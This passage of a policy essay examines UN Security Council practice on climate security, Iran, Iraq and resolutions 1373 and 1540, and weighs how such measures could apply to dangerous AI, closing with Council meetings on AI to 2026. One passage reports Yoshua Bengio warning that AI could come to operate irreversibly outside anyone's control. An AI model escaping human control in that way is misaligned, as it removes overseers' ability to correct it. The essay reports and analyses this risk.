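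The UN's own press release, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, makes a more serious mistake. It states twice that the Council was acting "under Chapter VII" when it rejected the draft. Neither the draft nor the verbatim record of the vote mentions Chapter VII, and the draft does not determine that a threat to the peace exists. The mistake was probably careless. The press release also has Ireland's ambassador claiming 131 co-sponsors, where the record has 113.

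### The vote

Twelve Security Council members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021).

Two weeks before the vote, China had joined Russia and India in objecting to the draft. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) reports that other members, apparently including the United States, had warned the Chinese government that voting against it could damage China's image as a leader in climate diplomacy. Since Russia was going to veto the text anyway, China gave up little by abstaining.

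The co-sponsors included most European states, nearly two thirds of those in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 26 of the 54 in Africa. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, asked about the other 80 countries, which in his view did not support the draft. But a country that does not co-sponsor a draft does not necessarily oppose it. France, Kenya and Viet Nam voted for this one without co-sponsoring it, and some other governments tried to add their names after the deadline.

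France had not co-sponsored the draft because it feared that a veto would set back the Council's work on climate, and it urged Ireland to avoid a confrontation. The United States seems to have favoured a tougher line. SIPRI considers the veto predictable and the resolution's main purpose symbolic. The sponsors wanted to establish climate on the Council's agenda, as resolution 1325 had done in 2000 for women, peace and security.

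### The objections and the replies

Opponents' most common objection was that the Council was the wrong forum. India's ambassador, T.S. Tirumurti, argued that governments had spent nearly three decades negotiating climate policy by consensus under the UNFCCC, where every state has a say and members weigh emission cuts against finance and technology for poorer countries. He asked what the much smaller Council could do under the draft that governments could not already do under the UNFCCC.

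Geraldine Byrne Nason, the Irish ambassador, replied that the draft dealt with climate risks to the conflicts on the Council's agenda, "no more, no less". The American ambassador added that only the Council could build those risks into peacekeeping and conflict prevention. This largely answers Tirumurti's question, since climate conferences do not write peacekeeping mandates. Niger's ambassador, Abdou Abarry, asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 when the World Health Organization already existed. His comparison is a good reply to the claim that a specialised body excludes the Council, but a weaker one to Tirumurti's suspicion that the draft was a first step towards moving climate decisions to a smaller body. A promise about this one text could not remove that suspicion.

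The three letters also disputed the evidence, saying there was "no clear scientific background for equating climate change with security concerns". China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accepted that climate change could affect peace, but considered droughts, floods, food shortages and unfair distribution of resources more direct causes of conflict. He thought it was "far from clear" how climate change led to security risks. Byrne Nason called the evidence compelling and said the Council needed a way to collect more of it. Crisis Group had argued before the vote that the complexity of the link between climate change and conflict was a reason for the Council to bring climate scientists together with experts on violence.

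If the link is unclear, asking for a report on it seems reasonable. Nebenzia objected that peacekeepers with a short training course would assess the effects of climate change, and that the Council would receive their conclusions in official reports. His objection to the paragraphs on missions is fair, but the Secretary-General could have asked scientists to help with the main report.

Russia probably did not reject the link between climate change and security altogether. Four days before the vote, it circulated an alternative text on the Sahel that mentioned the effects of "environmental deterioration, including climate change" on stability. SIPRI notes that earlier in December the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia and takes decisions by consensus, had adopted a decision on the challenges of climate change. The OSCE cannot impose sanctions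 or authorise force, which may have made the subject easier for Russia to accept there.

A third complaint was about who was responsible for climate change. Tirumurti pointed out that many Council members were among the main contributors because of their historical emissions, and accused rich countries of using security to distract from their broken promises on climate finance. Zhang complained that the draft did not address "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle in the climate treaties that all states must act but rich ones owe more. He suggested that the Council set up a mechanism to monitor whether developed countries kept their commitments. Crisis Group interpreted this as a criticism of the Western sponsors rather than a serious proposal. Nebenzia blamed the vulnerability of many poor states on colonial rule and accused Western governments of shifting responsibility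 onto developing countries.

The sponsors had a weaker reply to this objection. They could point to the many developing countries that had co-sponsored the draft, and Niger's own historical emissions were low. But the draft addressed the consequences of climate change in poor countries without addressing its causes in rich ones. Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, voted for the draft but made the same criticism. He recalled that some of its strongest supporters had backed weaker commitments at the climate conference in Glasgow a month earlier, and he called on the Council to have "the moral courage to also deal with the major emitters".

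Russia's most distinctive objection was that the draft would give a pretext for intervention. Nebenzia called the draft a "ticking time bomb" because climate change affects every country, so Council members could put any government they disliked on the agenda. The Russian mission added, in a statement on the vote published in Interfax's *Russia votes against draft UN resolution on climate* (2021), that Western states wanted leverage over how others met their climate commitments. Dmitry Polyanskiy, Nebenzia's deputy, had told reporters two weeks earlier that trying to use Chapter VII for climate "might be very dangerous". The Quincy Institute's *Climate Change Resolution Fails to Pass UN Security Council* (2022) considered some of these objections valid and advised the United States and its European partners to take smaller steps instead of treating climate change as a universal security question.

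The text of the draft gives the pretext argument little support. The main report was to cover only places already on the agenda, missions were to keep to their existing mandates, and the UN was to coordinate with host countries. Nine members can add a country to the agenda without a climate resolution, because that vote is procedural and cannot be vetoed. Russia could also have vetoed any later sanctions. The argument is stronger as a prediction. The members' 1992 summit statement mentioned ecological sources of instability, in 2011 the Council expressed concern about possible long-term effects, and by 2021 most members were ready to speak of a "key risk". A government that wanted to stop this progression had some reason to act before the words became agreed language that later resolutions could repeat.

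### Why Ebola passed and climate change failed

The Ebola resolution was legally much bolder than the climate draft and still passed unanimously, so the strength of the wording cannot explain why the climate draft was vetoed.

One possible explanation is that members expected the Ebola outbreak to be over within a year or two, while a climate resolution would have made climate change a permanent subject with regular reports. This probably mattered, but the Council adopted its AIDS resolution unanimously in 2000, when nobody expected AIDS to disappear soon. That resolution, like the climate draft, was mostly about UN missions and their staff.

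AIDS and Ebola also differ from climate change because no government had caused either disease. In *The UN Security Council and Non-Traditional Security Threats*, Goodwin (2022) contrasts the single origin of a pandemic with the many sources of climate change, and expects the difficulties the Council had over COVID-19 to be worse for climate change. Every country emits greenhouse gases, though in very unequal amounts, so almost any discussion of the subject raises the question of who should cut emissions and who should pay.

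Members could say nothing about blame for COVID-19, but on climate change, saying nothing about it favoured the rich countries, as China, India and Kenya pointed out in different ways. A text that held major emitters to account might have satisfied Kenya, but the permanent members would have found it very hard to accept, since they include some of the largest past and present emitters. Perhaps no general wording would have had the support of all five.

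The permanent members also had more at stake than they did over Ebola. The climate draft itself would have cost governments even less than the appeals for Ebola aid, but the measures that might have followed it could have been extremely expensive. Russia, a major exporter of oil and gas, had an obvious interest in keeping the Council from using its enforcement powers on emissions. This is only a plausible motive, because Nebenzia did not give it as a reason and Russia could have vetoed such measures later.

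Like Burci and Quirin on Ebola, Goodwin thinks coercion is usually a poor response to dangers of this kind, but she allows an exception for a state that is "particularly uncooperative or negligent in managing the threat". That exception worried almost no one in the case of Ebola, but if it covered climate change, a government's critics could apply it to new coal plants or the clearing of a rainforest, which is roughly what Polyanskiy was warning about.

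Fear of setting a precedent seems to best explain the veto. The opponents accepted climate wording for particular regions and offered a text on the Sahel, but refused a general statement even when it was almost harmless. The Ebola finding set a narrower precedent because it covered a single outbreak in countries that had asked for help. Many of the states most exposed to climate change, including Niger and the Pacific islands, had also asked for help, but granting their request meant accepting a principle that applied to everyone.

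The sponsors' tactics may have contributed to the draft's failure. Mexico's ambassador said they had been flexible and had met most of the members' concerns. But Security Council Report had the impression that the sponsors used their last meetings with Russia to persuade it rather than to renegotiate the text, and SIPRI thought that supporters and opponents had for years largely failed to engage with each other's arguments. Adding a section on climate finance might have fully won over Kenya and perhaps persuaded India. It would have been less likely to change Russia's vote, because Russia had refused to discuss the text from October onward and opposed any general link between climate change and security.

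### Climate change in the Council since the veto

No government appears to have put another thematic climate draft to a vote by early December 2026. Crisis Group had expected none in 2022, partly because Brazil, another sceptic, was about to join the Council. Global Observatory's *Climate Change in the Security Council* (2023) gave a more hopeful outlook for 2023, since India's term had ended and likely supporters such as Switzerland and Japan were joining. But Russia and China, which had not supported the 2021 draft, were still permanent members.

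Supporters have mostly relied on methods that a veto cannot stop. In 2025 the informal expert group met on Afghanistan, the Horn of Africa, Central Africa, Haiti, West Africa and the Sahel, and Libya, often before the Council discussed the same places. Nine members, including Britain and France, had signed joint pledges to bring climate into the Council's work, and they made public statements about it before meetings on, for example, Yemen and South Sudan. According to the Climate Security Mechanism's *CSM 2025 Progress Report* (2026), more than 80 states belong to a group of friends on climate and security. The mechanism, a joint office of several UN bodies created in 2018, helps UN missions analyse climate risks.

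Climate wording also remains in some country mandates, though members now argue about it more. In May 2025 the Council renewed the mandate of its mission in South Sudan with a reference to "climate challenges", which one delegate called an "egregious" overemphasis, the United Nations reported. Such passages set out what a mission should pay attention to, without making climate change a threat to the peace.

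The biggest change since the veto is in the American position. The United States helped to stop the German draft in 2020, voted for the Irish and Nigerien draft in 2021, and turned against the subject again after Trump returned to office in January 2025. That September, Trump told the General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Three of the five permanent members now have strong reservations about the Council's work on climate, up from two in 2021.

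These positions were evident in November 2025, at the Council's first formal meeting of the year on climate. The United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict* records that the American delegate wanted the Council to go "back to basics" and concentrate on work directly related to peace and security. He also complained that one permanent member, evidently China, produced more than 26 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Russia's delegate again denied that science supported the link and warned of interference in states' internal affairs. China's delegate was willing to examine climate and security case by case in conflicts already on the agenda. The meeting took place under the agenda item "Threats to international peace and security", but that title did not amount to a finding, and the Council adopted nothing.

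Outside the Council, legal pressure on emitting states has grown. In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice found that states must act with due diligence and use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their control from causing significant harm to the climate system. In 2026, the General Assembly adopted a resolution to follow up the opinion (Firmin, 2026, *UN Climate Resolution*).

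The opinion concerns the duties of states, not the powers of the Council, so it does not make climate change a threat to the peace. But it weakens the claim that the Council has no wrongdoer to address demands to, because a state that fails to regulate its emitters may now be breaching a recognised duty. Supporters could use this in a future draft. It might also make large emitters more determined to prevent one, since a Council text would bring their legal duties before a body that can impose sanctions.

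The argument for leaving climate to the UNFCCC has also become harder to make. *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy* (Das, 2026) reports that COP31, the convention's annual conference, held in Antalya in November 2026, failed to reach consensus on an overarching political declaration, and that the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, called for changes to the process. Consensus gives every state a voice, as Tirumurti said, but it also makes this kind of failure possible. That is a weak argument for moving the negotiations to the Council, where a single permanent member can block a text that over a hundred governments support.

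Some governments are treating climate as a security matter on their own. Britain appointed a special envoy for climate security threats during COP31, according to the Associated Press's *UK appoints climate security envoy as Thunberg criticizes COP31 leaders* (2026). Five years earlier, the sponsors of the vetoed draft had given up their request for a UN envoy. Support in the Council may shrink a little. Denmark, Greece and Panama, which signed the joint pledges, leave at the end of 2026. Germany stood for election and lost, The National's *Germany fails to gain UN Security Council seat for first time* (2026) reports. Of the incoming members, Trinidad and Tobago co-sponsored the 2021 draft, but Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe did not.

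## From a finding to binding measures against a dangerous technology

The Security Council attached no enforcement measures to its resolutions on AIDS, Ebola and COVID-19, and the vetoed climate draft contained none either. The precedents for controlling a dangerous technology come from weapons cases, in which the Council has ordered one government to stop nuclear research, sent inspectors to destroy another's weapons plants, and required every state to pass new laws.

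Articles 40 to 42 of the UN Charter allow the Security Council to escalate from provisional measures to sanctions to force. The Council may skip a step if it thinks the milder measures would be inadequate.

### Ordering Iran to stop

Enrichment concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a nuclear reaction. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. Iran maintained that it only wanted fuel. By 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had investigated for more than three years and still could not rule out undeclared nuclear material in Iran. Iran had suspended enrichment voluntarily but then resumed it, and the agency's board asked it to stop again.

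On 31 July 2006 the Council turned this request into an order by adopting resolution 1696, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006). Acting under Article 40 "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA", the Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research and development, within a month. Fourteen members voted in favour. Qatar voted against because it wanted a few more days of diplomacy while the region was "inflamed".

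The Council did not state that Iran's programme was a threat to the peace. It said only that it was concerned about "proliferation risks" and was determined "to prevent an aggravation of the situation", a phrase from Article 40. John Bolton, the American ambassador, did call the pursuit of nuclear weapons a direct threat to international peace and security. Iran's delegate answered that a peaceful programme threatened nobody. The omission probably made the text easier for Russia and China to support, but it also let Iran argue that the Council had skipped a legal step.

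The case before the Council rested mostly on what inspectors did not know about Iran's nuclear work. They had not found a bomb, and members wanted the work to stop until someone could establish its purpose. A government worried about a foreign AI project would make a similar request but have less to rely on. Iran had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the IAEA had a right to inspect its declared sites, and everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do.

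Iran argued that its earlier suspension had been voluntary and that Article IV of the NPT protected its right to peaceful nuclear energy. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) considered both arguments hollow once the Council had adopted resolution 1696. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, the Council's order prevailed over any right in the NPT. Likewise, a government could not escape a binding order on AI by pointing to a trade agreement that guaranteed its access to chips.

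Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, agreed that the suspension was now mandatory but said any further measures would exclude military force. The text supports this, since it names Article 41 as the next step and requires "further decisions" for anything more.

### From a demand to sanctions

Iran rejected the demand. In August Nicholas Burns, an American official, predicted that a sanctions resolution would come in September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Rejects Security Council Demand*. But China and Russia had resisted the idea of sanctions, and the Council did not impose any until 23 December, 145 days after its demand.

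The Council adopted resolution 1737 unanimously. Acting under Article 41, it blocked trade with Iran in sensitive nuclear equipment and material, as the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) records. It also ordered Iran to give the IAEA the access needed to verify the suspension. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1737 (2006)* required all states to freeze the assets of people and entities on an attached list, and let the Council or its new sanctions committee add names.

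Such a list applies to companies through national law. When Britain reimposed these sanctions in 2025, its foreign ministry, the FCDO, listed companies including an airline, a shipping line and an aluminium parts maker. A British bank that released these companies' money would break British law.

The sanctions made some equipment harder to buy but did not stop enrichment. Straight after the vote, Kerr reported in *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* that Iran did not intend to give in. Iran went on adding centrifuges for years, then accepted limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with six powers. By then the United States and the European Union had imposed much harsher restrictions on Iranian oil and banking, so it is hard to say how much the UN measures contributed.

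### Disarming Iraq

Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required Iraq to accept the internationally supervised destruction of its chemical and biological weapons, all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the related research, development and manufacturing sites. Iraq also had to give up any material usable in a nuclear weapon. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile work, and the IAEA handled the nuclear work.

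Iraq had fifteen days to declare what it possessed and where. Inspectors then visited those places and any others that UNSCOM chose, destroyed what they found or watched Iraq destroy it, and set up long-term monitoring to prevent rebuilding. Meanwhile, the Council kept its ban on Iraqi oil exports, which it would lift only when Iraq had met the disarmament terms.

The inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent, but they had serious trouble establishing what remained. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons, and admitted the extent of this work only after the official who had run its weapons programmes defected. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. After the invasion of 2003, investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks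 in 1991 and no longer had a stockpile. Iraq had never managed to prove that it had disarmed, and ordinary Iraqis had lived under crippling sanctions for over a decade.

The Council has never imposed a more intrusive regime on a technology than it did in Iraq. The circumstances were unusual. Iraq had invaded a neighbour and lost a war, so its government was in no position to refuse. A country with a successful AI industry is unlikely to accept similar terms voluntarily.

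### Did resolution 1441 authorise force?

In resolution 678 of November 1990 the Council authorised Kuwait's allies to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out and "to restore international peace and security in the area". It has never authorised force mainly to destroy a weapons programme. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 on its own initiative, the Council unanimously condemned the strike in resolution 487.

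Resolution 1441 of November 2002 came closest. All fifteen members agreed that Iraq was in "material breach" of its disarmament duties and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. If Iraq failed to cooperate, inspectors would report to the Council, which would meet to consider the situation. The Council also recalled its repeated warnings to Iraq of "serious consequences".

The United States and Britain later argued that no further vote was necessary. They held that the ceasefire in resolution 687 had only suspended the 1990 authorisation to use force, and that a material breach ended the ceasefire and revived the authorisation. They pointed out that resolution 1441 required the Council to meet again but did not expressly require another decision.

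France, Russia and China had declared on the day of the vote that the resolution excluded any automatic use of force, and the American and British ambassadors had told the Council that it contained no "automaticity". Another weakness of the revival argument is that the Council had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait, and Kuwait had been free for twelve years. If the Council had set the ceasefire terms, presumably the Council should decide what followed a breach. Even Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, advised on 7 March 2003 that a second resolution would be the safest legal course, though he thought a reasonable case existed without one. The sponsors sought a second resolution, failed to find enough support, and invaded anyway. Most international lawyers consider the invasion unlawful.

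The dispute has made members more careful about wording. The 2006 Iran resolutions, for example, refer specifically to Articles 40 and 41. Members would view any draft on AI that threatened "serious consequences" with the same suspicion.

### Laws for every state

The Council's measures against Iran and Iraq each targeted a single country. Since 2001 it has also used Chapter VII to pass law-making resolutions, which impose general, open-ended duties on all states.

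The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Security Council Resolution 1373* (2001) on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution states that those attacks, "like any act of international terrorism", were a threat to international peace and security. The finding therefore covers such acts by anyone, anywhere, and has no end date.

Every state must make it a crime to raise money for terrorism and must freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts. It must also deny them safe haven, bring them to justice and control its borders well enough to stop them travelling. The Council used the weaker phrase "calls upon" when it asked states to exchange information and join treaties. One of those treaties was a 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which only four states had ratified by September 2001. The Council imposed some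 of the convention's main duties on all 189 UN members at once.

A committee of all fifteen Council members monitors the resolution with help from experts. States had to send a first report within 90 days and further reports by later deadlines (United Nations, *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution*, 2001). The committee cannot punish anyone, but it asks questions, arranges technical help and reports to the Council. Since 2004, a permanent expert staff has visited countries that agree to it.

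Every UN member eventually sent a first report, and many passed new laws on terrorist financing. Later rounds of reporting went less well, because small governments in particular grew tired of answering questionnaires. The Council had left "terrorism" undefined, so each government wrote its own definition, and some definitions were broad enough to use against peaceful opponents.

Resolution 1540 followed in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, which had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) affirmed that the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery "constitutes a threat to international peace and security", and that illicit trafficking in such weapons and related materials was also a threat. The Council was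 acting on something that might happen, since no terrorist group had acquired a nuclear weapon.

Three duties bind every state:

- It must give no support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use such weapons.
- It must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, possess or transfer them, or to finance or assist such attempts.
- It must control the underlying materials, which means accounting for them, guarding them, policing borders, and regulating exports, transit, brokering and financing.

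The Acronym Institute says the remaining paragraphs have mostly political weight. They include requests to draw up control lists, help poorer states and work with industry. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) notes that the resolution does not authorise force, so its effect depends mainly on whether the monitoring committee and supportive governments can get it implemented worldwide.

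The Council set up the committee for two years and has extended it repeatedly, most recently until 2032. States were slower to report than they had been on terrorism. First reports were due in October 2004, but 62 of the 191 members had sent nothing by April 2006. More than 180 states have now reported at least once. However, a report is only a government's account of its own laws, and the committee has found that practical controls, especially over biological materials, lag behind criminal prohibitions. The resolution has probably closed some legal gaps, but there is no way to know how many weapons it has prevented.

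### The objection that the Council is not a legislature

Unlike a treaty, a law-making resolution binds every UN member, including the great majority with no seat on the Council. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the permanent members negotiated resolution 1540 among themselves before opening the discussion to the ten elected members. The five permanent members all had nuclear weapons, but the duties they drafted concerned other people's weapons. In the public debate, India and others objected that the Council was assuming legislative powers the Charter had not given it.

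The critics have some historical support. At San Francisco in 1945, the Philippines proposed that the General Assembly should be able to enact binding rules of international law with the Council's approval. The proposal lost by 26 votes to 1. Governments that denied this power to the full membership are unlikely to have meant to give it to the Council, a small group of members.

Defenders reply that Article 39 lets the Council decide "what measures shall be taken" and does not limit them to one country. The judges in *Tadić* described the list in Article 41 as illustrative, which leaves room for requiring states to pass laws. If terrorism in general is a threat to the peace, an order to a single state would not deal with it. A treaty would take years, and the least cooperative governments could refuse to join. Chatham House also counts speed as an advantage of resolution 1540.

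In an influential 2005 article, the law professor Stefan Talmon defined legislation by the general and abstract duties it imposes, and argued that the Council could impose such duties within limits such as proportionality. Later practice mostly supports that view. States reported under both resolutions, and they might have refused if they had thought the resolutions unlawful. In September 2014, six days after asking governments for help with Ebola, the Council unanimously ordered all states to criminalise travel for terrorist purposes.

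The objection is therefore weak as a claim that these resolutions are void, but stronger as a warning about how governments will carry out rules they had no part in writing. The Acronym Institute reports that some distrust of resolution 1540 remained even after the drafters dealt with many of the concerns, and suggests that it was more about the process than the outcome. The Council also chose easy targets, since hardly any government openly defends terrorists or private makers of nerve gas. Rules for AI would apply to companies that governments license, tax and are often proud of, so governments would push much harder for a say in writing them.

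### Iran's sanctions return, and members dispute them

The Council ended its Iran sanctions after the 2015 nuclear deal, but resolution 2231 included a way to restore them, known as snapback. If a party to the deal notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions but not to stop them.

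The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded its limits. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany gave the notification. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. It failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the existing arrangement for six months. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

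Russia and China do not accept that the three European states' notification of a serious breach by Iran had legal effect. The Russian government argued, in Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the UN Security Council vote* (2025), that the three states had themselves violated resolution 2231 and bypassed its agreed procedure, so their notification was void and created no duties for anyone. On this view, the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the Iranian nuclear issue left the Council's agenda. Britain replied that the only requirement was a notification by a party that believed Iran was in serious breach. France said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the process had prolonged resolution 2231, which would end only once the nuclear issue was settled.

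The European reading is closer to the text, where the test is what the notifying state believes. Russia has a fair political point that the trouble began when the United States withdrew, but the three governments that gave the notification had not withdrawn. No court is likely to settle the matter soon. In the meantime, states that side with Russia and China can treat the sanctions as nonexistent.

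The system for supervising the sanctions on Iran has largely stopped working. The sanctions committee formally returned, along with a panel of experts to investigate violations. But Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that members had to approve the experts by consensus and never did. The dispute also disrupted other Council business. Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August 2026 the Council had gone a record eight months without agreeing on who should lead its committees that year.

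*UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. The next day the British ambassador told members that the sanctions committee still had no chair, and that Iran had admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power plant since June 2025 (MacIntosh, *A negotiated settlement is the only long-term solution*). Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and the IAEA has since been unable to verify what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade.

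On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the panel's mandate, although eleven members supported it. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* reports that the Russian delegation insisted the Council no longer had such an agenda item. On 1 October Britain maintained that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every state (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026)). The United States had begun to look for a substitute monitoring body. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) mentions one model, the team that a group of governments set up after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024. Such a team can publish its findings, but it does not speak for the Council.

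### Applying the tools to AI

The Council could adapt most of these measures to a dangerous AI project or the spread of dangerous AI if it found either to be a threat to the peace. Whether either qualifies is a separate question.

| Measure | Nearest precedent | What the Council could decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of training | 1696 | A named state must halt training above a set amount of computing | No international agency has the job of verifying it |
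| Chip export ban | 1737, 1540 | All states must stop sales to a named state or to unlicensed buyers | Buyers keep the chips they have and can rent others abroad |
| Inspection or closure of data centres | 687 | A state must admit inspectors and dismantle certain sites | The same buildings run ordinary services |
| Reports on training runs | 1373, 1540 | All states must make developers report large runs, and must pass on the results | Governments mostly report on themselves |
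| Asset freezes | 1737, 1373 | All states must freeze the funds of listed companies | A company's home state can protect it |

Chips are the easiest part of AI to control because they are physical goods and very few firms can make the most advanced ones. A handful of governments could therefore enforce most of a ban. Customers abroad could still get around an export ban by renting computing power over the internet, since no chips would cross a border. The Council could legally close this loophole, because Article 41 expressly allows it to interrupt communications as well as trade, but governments would have to make cloud companies check what their customers were doing.

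Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But inspectors who find one still would not know what its computers are working on. Inspectors can measure how far a uranium sample has been enriched. To inspect AI, they would need access to records, code and staff, and would have to tell a forbidden training run from the many lawful jobs on the same machines. Companies would fear exposing trade secrets, and governments would fear exposing military ones. Iraq's long concealment of its biological programme suggests that a determined government could mislead inspectors for years even while letting them in.

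A reporting requirement would be the mildest first measure and the closest to resolutions 1373 and 1540. The Council could set a threshold of computing power and require every state to collect reports on training runs above it. Developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the dangerous models. A committee could update the threshold if it had a chair and its members could agree, conditions the Iran committee has not met.

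All of these measures reach private companies only through states. An asset freeze could badly hurt a developer that depends on foreign banks, investors or chip suppliers, even if its own government refused to cooperate. It would do much less harm to a company with plenty of money and customers at home, and the owners could move staff and equipment to a new, unlisted company. Courts might also obstruct a listing made without fair procedure, as in *Kadi*.

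Another problem with using Resolution 1540 as a template for AI is that it defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". That works for smugglers, because hardly any government licenses a private firm to make nerve gas for the firm's own purposes. But an AI developer licensed by its government might well fall outside the definition. An AI version of the resolution would have to regulate lawful companies or require governments to withdraw permission from some of them.

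Part of resolution 1540 may already apply to AI. States must control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that could be used to design or produce weapons of mass destruction. If a government put a model capable of designing a biological weapon on its list, it would arguably have to secure the model and regulate its export. But the Council only "calls upon" states to draw up such lists, so a government could leave AI off its list.

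The precedents offer little help once a dangerous model exists. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a file of numbers that someone can copy in minutes and store on an ordinary drive. Inspectors cannot currently account for several hundred kilograms of Iranian uranium, and they would be far less likely to find every copy of a file. Destroying the data centre where the model was trained would not remove copies held elsewhere. If the developer had already published the weights, a Council order to withdraw them would have little effect.

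An order would therefore be most useful before training finished, or at least before the weights left the developer's building. After that, the Council could still try to restrict hardware, because running a very large model for many users takes many chips. That would limit how widely people could use the model but might not stop a small group with enough machines to run one copy.

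## Artificial intelligence before the Council, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council has not applied any of these measures to AI. Its members have discussed the technology regularly since July 2023 but have produced very little text on it. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, came to the Council to warn members about AI.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
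| 18 July 2023 | Briefing convened by Britain, the first formal meeting on AI | Speeches only |
| 19 December 2024 | Briefing convened by the United States, mostly on AI in conflicts | Speeches only |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate convened by South Korea | Speeches only |
| 31 December 2025 | Joint statement by Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece | A text of four members, not of the Council |
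| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts | No text reported |
| 23 September 2026 | Briefing convened by France on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day | No text reported |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change | No text reported |

### The first three meetings

At the British meeting in July 2023, members talked mainly about autonomous weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks, as the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* records. Ecuador's delegate was referring to robots on the battlefield when he warned of an "existential challenge that this Council ignores at its peril".

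Two outside speakers were more worried about AI itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AI threatened security because people could misuse it and its behaviour was hard to predict. A system that helps scientists understand biology, for example, might also help someone build a biological weapon. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said AI carried a risk of human extinction, and suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security, which it has not created.

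In October 2024 the Council agreed on a presidential statement, drafted by Switzerland, about science, technology and innovation in general. In it, members committed to considering scientific advances more systematically, particularly their effects on peace and security. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) listed no other Council statement or resolution among the UN's documents on AI.

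The United States, under President Joe Biden, convened the second formal meeting that December. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, warned of destructive and hard-to-trace cyberattacks and promoted a new network of national AI safety institutes. But Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told members there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. He was speaking about the models of 2024, before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers.

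Loss of control received more attention in September 2025, when South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired an open debate, a format in which non-members of the Council may also speak. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, told the Council that some systems could surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years. He described a point at which AI "could operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control" (United Nations transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability was small, and to invest in ways of verifying agreements between countries that do not trust each other.

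The American answer was hostile. Donald Trump was president again by then, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that he also counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress. The American government had itself brought the subject to the Council nine months earlier.

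### A statement by four members

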